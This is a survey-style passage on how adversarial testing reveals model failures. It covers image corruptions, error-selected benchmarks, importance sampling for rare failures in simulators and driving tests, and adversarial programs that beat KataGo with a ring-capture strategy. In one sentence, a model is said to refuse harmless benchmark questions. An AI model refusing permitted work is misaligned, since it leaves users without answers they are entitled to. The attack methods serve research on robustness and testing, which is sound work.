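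Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from individual images in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. They tested 44 classifiers on pictures that had been photographed again, from either a screen or a print. Because recapturing pictures takes effort, they examined whether they could use easier synthetic tests to choose which pictures to recapture first. They made 18 corrupted copies of each picture and recorded the average probability that the classifier gave to the right label. They then ranked the pictures that the classifier had originally got right, with the lowest averages first.

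Under mild recapture conditions, the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest by corruption score contained 67% of the failures from screens and 45% of those from prints, compared with about 20% for a random selection. Ranking by the classifier's confidence in the clean version captured 58% and 36% of these failures, and ranking by 18 gentler changes, such as geometric shifts, captured 60% and 37%. When Wei and colleagues swapped the corruption scores between pictures of the same class, most of the predictive power disappeared, so the scores contained information about the particular picture and not just about which kinds of object are difficult.

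Under the harshest print conditions, the method ranked images little better than guessing. The experiment used corruptions, not computed attacks. It still shows that artificial alterations can point to real failures on individual images, and a weak correlation across whole models does not rule this out.

### Adversarial examples as a worst case of shift

In 2019, critics of the field's focus on small perturbations argued that adversarial examples are one instance of a wider problem. Models learn whichever patterns in the training data predict the right label, including superficial ones, and they fail when later data no longer contain those patterns. An attack is then a distribution shift that moves every input to the worst point the attacker's rules allow. On this view, a model that fails under ordinary shifts will always have errors for an attacker to find, and researchers who study only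 tiny gradient-based changes will miss most of the ways models are fragile. The critics wanted harder and more varied test sets.

Their main evidence was a study of image frequencies. Any picture can be broken down into wave patterns, from low frequencies, which carry broad areas of light and dark, to high frequencies, which carry fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) first showed that a classifier can recognise many images from very little of this information. They removed everything except high frequencies from ImageNet pictures, until people could barely see anything in them. A network trained and tested on these pictures still got over 50% right. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%.

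Next, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, at constant strength, and recorded how often three networks made mistakes. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on noisy images or attacked images were much less sensitive to high frequencies, but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. With stronger noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either other network.

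This may explain why the attack-trained network of Ford and colleagues lost accuracy on images with fog or altered contrast. Some accounts of the debate report the drop from 85.7% to 55.3% as the result for fog, but Yin and colleagues report it for the most severe change of contrast. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies, whereas noise affects high ones much more. Training against attacks seems to have made the network ignore fine detail and rely more on the broad patterns that fog disturbs.

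A corruption's frequencies only partly explain how well a network handles it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average frequencies as fog, expecting better results on foggy images, but accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Training on a more varied mixture of image changes worked better, improving performance on nearly all the corruptions.

The researchers whose work prompted the criticism agreed with much of it. They accepted that small perturbations are a tiny subset of the changes that models should withstand. But they had aimed to show that models rely on patterns people cannot perceive, and small perturbations suit that purpose because people cannot see them. If models also relied on other imperceptible patterns, this would strengthen their case. They added that most researchers had regarded sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear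 as models improved, whereas patterns that help a model get the right answer are useful for it to keep.

The two sides therefore disagreed more about priorities than about facts, and the evidence supports part of each position. The experiment with high frequencies alone supports the claim that useful patterns can be invisible to people. It did so without an attack, so perturbations are not the only way to show that models rely on such patterns. Attack-trained ResNet-50s lost accuracy in the tests by Taori and colleagues, as one would expect if the training had stopped them from using useful patterns.

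The critics were right that resistance to small perturbations is poor evidence of resistance to natural shifts. The term "worst case" can obscure the reason, which is that a perturbation is the worst case only within the permitted set S. Fog changes pixels by far more than the 2 steps out of 255 that a typical attack allows, so it lies outside S, and a model that makes no errors inside S could still fail in fog. To cover fog with this method, a tester would have to think of fog and add it to S.

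Attacks may nonetheless help to find the broader weakness. Yin and colleagues noticed that perturbations against an ordinary network consist mostly of high frequencies, while those against an attack-trained network shift towards low ones. A developer who attacked the attack-trained network again and examined the new perturbations would have had a clue that it now depended too much on low frequencies. Testing it on a few foggy photographs would have revealed the problem more directly. Yin and colleagues also found fixed wave patterns that raised ImageNet error rates above 90% with a single query per picture, although people could still recognise what the pictures showed.

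### Hardened vision-language models

The classifiers that Taori and colleagues compared date from 2020 or earlier, and most learned from ImageNet alone. Newer models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures. CLIP, an early and widely used example, matches images to text and serves as the visual component of many chat models. Developers have given some versions of CLIP extra training against attacks, and recent tests of these versions mostly agree with the older results.

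In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 openly available vision-language models, including six hardened versions of CLIP. The hardened versions averaged 34% on ImageNet-A and 32% on photographs of objects with misleading written labels attached, such as a sticker naming another object. Ordinary CLIP was more robust. SigLIP2, a newer family with no special training against attacks, did best on nearly all the tests. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may be the reason, which would fit what Taori and colleagues found about data.

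*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports a similar pattern for chat models that describe pictures. Models that used two hardened versions of CLIP lost over 50% of their performance on pictures with snow, frost, blur, noise or fog, and those with ordinary CLIP did best on every type of corruption. Attack training had, however, improved the small CIFAR-10 networks on most types of noise and blur. The side effects of hardening thus seem to depend on the model and the task, and developers have to measure them each time.

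Other recent evidence on synthetic tests is more mixed. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that multimodal models get steadily worse as a shift grows, whether the shift is natural or consists of added blur, frost, typing errors or replaced words. Synthetic changes may therefore be a reasonable guide to the general trend. But *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that large pretrained models that do well on datasets with carefully controlled shifts are often less effective on real-world datasets, where several unnoticed shifts can occur together. None of these papers repeats the 2020 comparison across hundreds of models, so they offer no direct modern equivalent of its correlations.

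Jia and colleagues also searched for failures by changing text descriptions instead of pixels. A program combined and mutated descriptions of animal scenes, gave them to an image generator, and kept the descriptions whose pictures a classifier most often got wrong. After eight generations, pictures made from the surviving descriptions fooled the classifier more than 84% of the time. One example described two green dogs in clothes, stretching on a foggy day. Ordinary CLIP scored 38% on the resulting pictures. Unlike a pixel attack, this kind of search produces words a developer can read and act on, such as "foggy". However, some of the scenes are very different from anything a camera is likely to record.

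### Keeping the inputs that models get wrong

Error-selected test sets contain natural inputs, but people choose those inputs by looking for a model's errors, as an attacker would.

ImageNet-A is the best-known example for images. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built it from large numbers of pictures of ImageNet objects downloaded from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. The paper discarded pictures that ResNet-50 classifiers labeled correctly, as well as any where a classifier gave the correct label a probability above 15%. ImageNet's own test set was too small for this, since the first round of filtering would have left some classes with no pictures. The final set has 7,500 pictures from 200 classes, and people label about 90% of them correctly.

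DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, where random guessing gives 0.5%. The errors were therefore not specific to ResNet-50. Both networks relied on similar patterns learned from similar data, and ordinary photographs were enough to reveal this. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) also reports that adversarial training worsened results there, and that ten times as much training data raised accuracy by less than 10%.

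The difficulty did not last, however. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for stronger ones, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On unfiltered test sets, accuracy fell less at first, but later models recovered the loss much more slowly. They describe a similar case in language. When researchers published Swag, a filtered test of common sense, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

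For text, people often write questions while a model answers them in real time, aiming for ones it gets wrong. Members of the quiz community have written trivia questions this way, and paid workers have tried to fool fact-checking systems and offensive-language detectors. It is hard to separate the effect of the writers trying to be difficult from the effect of the organisers keeping the questions that the model got wrong.

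Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, separated them with a randomised experiment. They asked workers to write five questions about each short Wikipedia passage they were given, and randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group earned a bonus for every question that fooled BERT, another for every question that fooled a different model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing a model. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

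The results below are for three models trained on the same 23,100 older questions. They give the percentage of answers that matched the reference answer exactly.

| Test questions | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older questions, like those in training | 73.3 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| New questions, written without a model | 32.5 | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| New questions written to fool BERT, chosen at random | 29.6 | 28.6 | 29.6 |
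| New questions written to fool BERT, successful ones only | 0.0 | 7.3 | 7.5 |

Scores were only three or four points lower on questions written to fool BERT than on questions from workers who had no model to beat. Most of the extra difficulty came from keeping only the questions that did fool BERT. BERT scored zero on those by construction, and the other two models scored about 7%, so they shared most of BERT's errors.

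The largest loss, about 40 points, came from moving to new questions by new writers. This natural shift exposed a great deal of weakness without anyone searching for it. Part of the loss arose because all three new sets used passages on which BERT had been fooled at least once. BERT also scored 69% on the ordinary new questions after training on others like them, which suggests that unfamiliar style was a large part of the problem.

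Kaushik and colleagues mainly tested whether adversarial questions make good training data. Models trained on them usually did better on other adversarial sets, in one case by more than nine points, but worse across 12 ordinary datasets from other domains. At least for training, errors that are easy to provoke are apparently not the ones that matter most in other domains. More of the adversarial questions required reasoning about numbers, which indicates that the writers expected models to be weak at it.

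### Right once and right every time

Humanity's First Exam applies the same idea to the leading models of 2026, using a set of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by AI, and used them to define categories such as counting objects or following a rule. They wrote new questions in each category, then made variants of every question by changing names, order or visual details. They selected both the original questions and the variants based on the errors a panel of seven models made. The final set has 136 families of four questions each.

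The test separates two things that ordinary accuracy combines. Each model answers each question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, single-try accuracy is c/6, and the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers out of c. A model with five correct answers out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but a consistency of only 5/15, or 33%. For a family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the consistency of its four questions, so a model has to be right 16 times in a row.

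Models can differ much more in their family scores than in their single-try scores. On a single try, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, a gap of 6.6 points. Their family scores were 63.0% and 92.4%, a gap of 29.4 points. Some of the difference came from Claude refusing harmless questions, because refusals counted as failures.

If errors were independent and equally likely on every attempt, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 92% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. A tester would find most of these by asking each question once. Across all 18 models, however, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right. Repeating these ordinary questions can reveal failures that a single try misses.

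The variants also mattered, because failing one question only weakly predicted that a model would fail the others in its family. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. This variant did not come from a gradient computation, although the panel's errors had helped to select it. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the weakness persisted in newer models.

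The results also point to a failure mode in the strict sense. About 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, especially misjudging positions and miscounting objects, and many involved partly hidden objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. People found the visual questions easiest, so a developer relying on intuition about difficulty would probably have looked for errors elsewhere.

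### Scores on selected errors

When a test set is built from questions that models got wrong, low scores on it are partly a result of that selection. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions, excluded every question that any leading model of the time could answer. According to the University of Sydney (2026), this explains why models that scored above 90% on popular tests did poorly on the exam when it first appeared.

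Let g be the model used for selection and f the model under test. Over the pool of inputs from which the set was drawn, the failure rate of f is

P(f wrong) = P(f wrong | g wrong) · P(g wrong) + P(f wrong | g right) · P(g right)

A test set selected from model g's errors measures only P(f wrong | g wrong), the rate at which model f fails on inputs that g got wrong. If f and g are the same deterministic model, this rate is 100%, whether the model fails on half the candidate inputs or on one in a million.

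The missing terms can even reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 questions, g gets 100 wrong. Model A fails on 60 of those 100 and on 200 of the others, while model B fails on 90 of the 100 and on 20 of the others. A has the lower error rate on the 100 selected questions (60% against 90%) but the higher one on the whole pool (2.6% against 1.1%). B shares more of g's errors, perhaps because the two had similar training data.

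Selection by several models reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. On Humanity's First Exam, the panel models that Kelly and colleagues retested scored between 60% and 85% on a single try, compared with 96% to 98% for the five best newer models. Some of that difference must be due to progress and some to selection, but the scores alone aren't enough to determine how much is due to each.

Test builders could estimate a failure rate if they kept a random sample of the discarded inputs, recorded how many inputs they started with, and tested new models on both the selected inputs and the sample. The rate would describe only the original pool. For ImageNet-A, that pool is pictures downloaded from three websites, which may have little in common with the pictures a particular camera takes. Questions written to fool a model don't come from any pool of ordinary use. Prompts that developers select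 from real traffic because they caused misbehaviour are also biased towards failures, but they come from the use the developers care about.

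## Searching for rare failures in simulators and games

Testers who use a simulator generate every situation themselves and know how likely it was, unlike people who build a test set by selecting errors. They can therefore favour situations likely to cause failures and still work out how often those failures would occur in normal use. Games offer similar control, and nobody needs to judge whether a lost game is a failure.

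### Learning where an agent fails from its weaker versions

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested two kinds of simulated agent that had learned by trial and error in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks in the racing game TORCS and failed if the car hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and it failed if the body fell over.

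Each run, or episode, starts from an initial condition x, a track or a pose drawn from a fixed distribution p(x). Chance also affects the outcome, so the same x may lead to a failure in one episode and not in another. Let f\*(x) be the probability of failure from x. A tester who knew f\* could find a failure quickly by running the agent repeatedly from the x where f\* is highest.

Testers don't know f\*, and the finished agent fails too seldom to teach it to them. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Repeating that many episodes would yield two or three falls, which is far too few to train a predictor. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from the agent's own training, when it was weaker and failed more often. Their procedure has four steps:

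1. For each training episode, record the initial condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training method was adding to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. Drop the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed very often.
2. Train a small neural network f to predict failure from the other recorded values.
3. Draw 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, from p(x) and use the network to rate the finished agent's risk on each.
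4. Run the agent only on the riskiest one. If it succeeds, draw a new batch and repeat.

Rating a track takes far less computing than simulating a drive on it, so the tester can discard 999 of every 1,000 tracks without simulating them. Uesato and colleagues compared this search with random testing on five agents of each kind. They also tried a simpler method that replays the initial conditions from the agent's failures during training, starting with the most recent. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, with the range over the five agents in brackets.

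| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replaying failures from training | – | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Search with the predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the typical humanoid agent, 300,000 random episodes would have about a 7% chance of showing no falls. Most developers test for much less time than they train, so they would probably have concluded that their agent didn't fall. Replaying old failures worked much better for most of the humanoid agents, but one had learned to handle every pose that had once made it fall, though it still fell from others.

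The savings in time are smaller, because the predictor itself needs training. Random testing took 77 hours to find a humanoid failure, while search with the predictor took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training. Random testing would thus have found these failures too. A developer with a fast simulator might accept the longer wait, but few could run 110,000 attempts with a physical robot.

The search took every initial condition from p(x) without altering a track or a pose, so a random tester could have drawn the same ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence for adversarial search, but it does not support the claim that testers need perturbations.

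### Recovering the true rate from a biased sample

Uesato and colleagues used *importance sampling* to estimate how often the agents fail in normal use. They sampled likely failures more often than they naturally occur, then gave each one less weight to compensate.

Suppose that the tester draws n initial conditions from a new distribution q(x) instead of p(x). Let c be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

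P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xₜ) · cₜ, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

If q makes some track ten times as common as it should be, a crash on it counts as a tenth of a crash. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate. To see why, take the expected value of a single term:

∫ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f\*(x) dx = ∫ p(x) · f\*(x) dx

The q's cancel, so the right-hand side equals the failure rate under the original distribution. This holds for any q that gives nonzero probability to every condition from which the agent could fail.

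Suppose that 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, and that the car crashes on one in ten of these and never crashes elsewhere. Its crash rate is 0.1%, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random episodes will include no crash. A tester who puts hairpins in half of the episodes will see about 50 crashes in 1,000. Hairpins are 50 times more common in this test than in random episodes, so each crash counts as 0.02 of a crash, and the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%.

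Any such q gives estimates that are correct on average, but some give estimates with much lower variance than others. The variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)·√f\*(x), so a track with a 25% chance of a crash should appear five times as often, relative to its natural frequency, as a track with a 1% chance. Since f\* is unknown, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor f instead. They drew tracks from p(x), accepted each with probability √f(x), and ran the agent only on the accepted tracks.

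They counted how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. For driving, importance sampling needed 750 and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. These savings of about 14 and 34 times are much smaller than those for finding a single failure. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion.

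Finding the true failure rates required random tests over five million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. Testers who use importance sampling because they can't run that many random tests won't be able to check their estimates against the true rates.

A more practical use was choosing between versions of an agent. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of them still had no recorded failures, so random testing couldn't rank those 36. Importance sampling soon identified the weak ones and led to a choice more than three times as reliable. Taking the last version would have been a poor rule because reliability didn't improve steadily with training.

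### When the finished agent fails in new ways

The whole method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to those of the finished one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the failure probability is a product,

f\*(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

where g is the difficulty of the situation and h is the weakness of the agent version θ. An early version that fails 1,000 times as often supplies examples of difficult situations 1,000 times as fast. Errors in h don't matter, since multiplying every predicted risk by the same number changes neither the ranking of the tracks nor the weights. They acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

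Suppose, in the invented example, that 0.1% of tracks have a chicane, and that the finished car always crashes there although earlier versions drove through safely. The true crash rate is now 0.2%. The predictor wrongly predicts that chicanes are harmless, so the tester draws one only once in 100,000 episodes, and a crash on it would count as 100 crashes. The estimate is still unbiased, but that is weak reassurance about any single test. With 1,000 episodes per test, 99% of tests include no chicane and give an estimate of about 0.1%, while the other 1% give an estimate of about 10%.

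Uesato and colleagues designed their humanoid predictor to give a higher risk to poses unlike any in its training data, so that the search does not simply avoid them. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and relying on the random estimate if those tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, and it would catch a new kind of failure if it were fairly common. Both kinds of test could still miss a failure that is new and very rare.

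### Errors close to images that a model gets right

A search can also start from an input the model handles correctly and look for a failure nearby. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, did this for image classifiers. They rendered half a million pictures of objects in 11 categories, choosing the camera position, viewing direction and lighting at random from known ranges. They trained classifiers on these pictures and tested them on new ones generated the same way, so the training and test data had the same distribution.

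CMA-Search starts with an image that a classifier labels correctly. It generates several slightly different camera settings, renders an image from each, and keeps the settings for which the classifier gives the correct label the lowest probability. It then centres the next set of variations on those settings. The search stops at the first wrong label or after 15 rounds, and all camera settings stay within the ranges used in training.

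For ResNet18, a common image network, the search found an error near 71% of the correctly labelled pictures, and the camera had moved by an average of only 1.83% of its range. Changing the lights instead of the camera worked for 42% of pictures. The results for all seven networks are as follows:

| Network | Wrong on random pictures | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the lights |
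|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 18% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 20% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 24% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 25% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT, distilled | 36% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT | 37% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT | 42% | 85% | 65% |

It is unclear how much the search added, because these networks were wrong on 18% to 42% of random pictures (first column of figures). A tester using random pictures would have seen failures almost at once. If errors were spread evenly over objects, 15 random pictures would include at least one error 95% of the time for the best network and more often for the others. The networks also rank in nearly the same order by random error rate as by the camera search. The search rates come from ten repeats with 20 pictures each, so small differences between networks may be due to chance.

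The search did show that errors lie close to successes. Madan and colleagues plotted the camera and light settings of misclassified pictures and found no clear pattern, such as more errors on upside-down objects. The plots and the search suggest that a developer could not avoid errors by keeping the camera within a certain region, which might not have been clear from the random results alone. It is less clear how much the steering contributed. Comparing the search with small random camera movements, as Engstrom and colleagues did for rotations, would help settle this.

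Madan and colleagues also ran the search on a simpler task. Each example was a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and all between 20 and 40 for the other. Networks scored over 99% on random test examples, but unless the training set was extremely large, the search found an error near almost every example they classified correctly. With 500 numbers per example, even ten million training examples didn't make the networks robust.

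For one network with 20 numbers per example, the search succeeded on only 14% of examples. When the researchers retrained it on the same data from different random starting weights, the search succeeded on 99%. They searched only networks that had scored over 99% on the random test, so that test could not have distinguished the robust network from the fragile ones.

All the errors in this experiment lay within the permitted ranges, but describing them as "within the training distribution" can make them sound more typical than they were. They were close to the edge of a class's region, where a randomly drawn example almost never falls. They hardly affect the failure rate, but they matter if somebody is looking for them.

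### Dangerous traffic in realistic proportions

Someone testing a self-driving car in a simulator can also choose how the vehicles around it drive. If they all drive as people normally do, crashes are so rare that a convincing test may need hundreds of millions of miles. Making them all drive aggressively causes frequent crashes, but then the tester can't tell from those crashes how safe the car would be on a real road.

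Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) combined the two in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They first built a simulation of ordinary motorway traffic from recordings of drivers in Michigan. Once a second, each simulated vehicle either changes lane to the left or right or applies one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. Each manoeuvre is as likely as it was among real drivers in a similar situation. The distributions of speeds and of gaps between vehicles closely matched those in the recordings.

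They then trained the surrounding vehicles to recognise moments when a particular manoeuvre would endanger the car under test. At such a moment, one selected vehicle becomes much more likely to make that manoeuvre, while all the others continue to drive normally. The crash rate stays valid because of the same reweighting that Uesato and colleagues used. If the simulator changes the odds at K moments, a crash counts as

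w = ∏ₖ p(aₖ | sₖ) / q(aₖ | sₖ)

Here aₖ is the manoeuvre the selected vehicle made in traffic situation sₖ, p is its natural probability, and q is its probability in the test. If one driver in 10,000 would cut in at a certain moment and the simulator makes this happen half the time, a resulting crash counts as 0.0002 of a crash. Ordinary manoeuvres need no correction because p and q are equal for them.

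The changes have to be sparse because the weights multiply. Suppose that each altered choice gives a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average weight remains 1, but the average squared weight grows, and it roughly determines how many extra runs the estimate needs. It is 1.25ᴷ for K altered choices, which is about 2 for three choices and about five billion for 100. An hour of traffic involves many thousands of choices. Feng and colleagues could leave nearly all of them unchanged because most serious crashes involve few vehicles and develop quickly. In 2018, about 91.5% of fatal injuries in US traffic came from crashes with one or two vehicles.

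This mixture matched the accuracy of testing in purely natural traffic with several orders of magnitude fewer test miles. The researchers developed the method further in 2023. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, the later version trains the surrounding vehicles only on the dangerous moments in the driving data and removes the long uneventful stretches. It made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. The researchers also tried it with a physical car on test tracks, using augmented reality to surround the car with simulated traffic.

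Reweighting also keeps far-fetched scenarios from distorting the estimated crash rate. A manoeuvre that real drivers would almost never make has a tiny p, so a crash it causes adds almost nothing to the estimate. Importance sampling corrects for the tester's choice of scenarios, but the estimate still depends on how accurately p describes the way people drive. The 2021 recordings covered dry motorways in daylight and included about 14,000 lane changes. If a type of lane change never appeared among them, frequencies taken directly from the data give it a probability of zero, and the estimate leaves out any crashes it would cause. By the rule of three, its true frequency could still be as high as about 1 in 4,700 lane changes.

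Work from 2025 controls how extreme the scenarios are more directly, by letting testers set the difficulty. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* tests a car in traffic at difficulty settings such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.2, the other vehicle changes speed smoothly and hardly disturbs the car behind it. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) also lets testers adjust the level of hostility. This helps them avoid absurdly aggressive traffic and find the level at which a car starts to fail. But because a difficulty score isn't a probability, testers can't convert crashes at 0.8 into a crash rate unless they also know how often real drivers behave that way.

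### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

A driving simulator contains mostly situations its designers thought to include, but an opponent in the board game Go can use legal moves to create situations nobody planned. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself and played far better than any human.

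The adversarial program played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. An untrained adversary would otherwise lose every game and learn little, so it first played early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more deeply before each move.

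The adversary first exploited an almost trivial weakness by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in force. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing at such moments, and the adversary lost all its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the corrected program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

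KataGo's search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where it plays far better than the best humans, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary. At one million visits it lost 82% of 50 games, and at ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on powerful home computers, it lost 72% of 50. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary was a weak enough Go player that amateurs could beat it.

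The adversary was trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. People can describe and learn this strategy, unlike the pixel changes in many adversarial perturbations, which no person could reproduce or explain.

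The attack also involved no perturbation, since the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Wang and colleagues contrast this with another group's attack, which inserted two extra moves into a game and made KataGo play badly when it searched very little. They consider that input unrealistic because, in the altered record, KataGo appeared to have just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could force moves on an opponent would have easier ways to win.

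The 97% figure is KataGo's failure rate against an opponent who creates the dangerous position every time, not its rate in ordinary games.

### Whether ordinary games had shown the weakness

KataGo had been public since 2019, and amateurs and professionals trained with it. Wang and colleagues learned of the ring weakness when their adversary exploited it, and they knew of nobody who had done so before.

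Ordinary play had exposed other weaknesses. Go programs often misjudged ladders, a long diagonal chase that beginners learn early, and made mistakes in some very complicated openings. They also sometimes failed to detect that a very large group of stones was about to be captured. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had corrected or reduced these faults by giving the network extra information or adding particular openings to its training. In hindsight, the trouble with large groups looks like a hint of the ring weakness, but nobody had connected the two.

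The main obstacle was that the relevant positions were rare. In comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that large rings in danger of capture probably arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. At a 0.1% rate, a tester would need about 3,000 random games for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

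KataGo's users must have played far more games than that, so dangerous rings had probably appeared. But a misjudged ring causes a visible failure only if the opponent notices that it can be captured. When KataGo plays itself, both sides share the misjudgement, and human opponents were usually losing too badly to test it. More random games would therefore have helped less than the formula implies.

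Wu thinks the error came from how the network counts *liberties*, the empty points next to a group. An opponent who fills all of them captures the group. Each layer of the network passes information only between neighbouring points, so the simplest way to count is for each stone to add its own liberties to the total it receives and pass the result along. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the count can keep circulating and include the same liberties two or three times, so the group looks much safer than it is. Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right.

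Once somebody suspected that Go programs misjudged rings, no search was necessary to confirm it. Wu set up test positions by hand for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them badly. A tester could have done the same years earlier with natural data, using the few professional games that contained large rings. This would have taken very little work, but the tester would have needed a reason to think that rings were special.

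One of Wang's co-authors had already exposed a different failure by designing a board position. Black can always win from this position by connecting a few separated groups, which people find simple. KataGo, playing Black against a copy of itself, lost 40% of the time. The position is quite unlike anything in a real game, but it helped inspire the project.

Other methods could therefore have found the ring weakness, but people discovered it through adversarial search, after three years of heavy public use had not revealed it. Among the cases in simulators and games, this is the strongest evidence that attacks can reveal a kind of failure nobody expected.

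### Repairs that passed the old attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat a version using moderate search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary began to win again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo, for which the developers had added more ring positions. They also built their own defence, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

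| Version of KataGo | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original | 1,600 | 0 of 400 games |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | From the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |

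Testers can't judge a repair just by repeating the attack that prompted it. The original adversary won 0 of 400 games after the repair, so by the rule of three its true win rate was probably below 0.75%, but an adversary that has adapted to the repair could win more often. Any fixed test set, including one built from natural games, would have the same limitation. To claim that KataGo is secure against hostile opponents, testers need to run a new search after every change.

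The repairs increased the computing needed for attacks. Wang and colleagues used over 1,150 GPU-days to retrain their adversary, and it won fewer games than the same amount of computing would have achieved against the original program. They thought that much more training on such positions might eventually make an attack impractical. In the nine-round defence, however, the separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computing used for KataGo's defence.

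Nearly all of the successful adversaries used some form of ring. The rings differed in size, position and contents. These differences are minor to a person, and the defence is the same, but KataGo's training on one form carried over poorly to others. Training doesn't push an adversary to find a second weakness while the first still wins, so repeated attacks may be a poor guide to how many kinds of failure a system has. Tseng and colleagues found one exception by starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned the ring strategy. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, which leads to disaster because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

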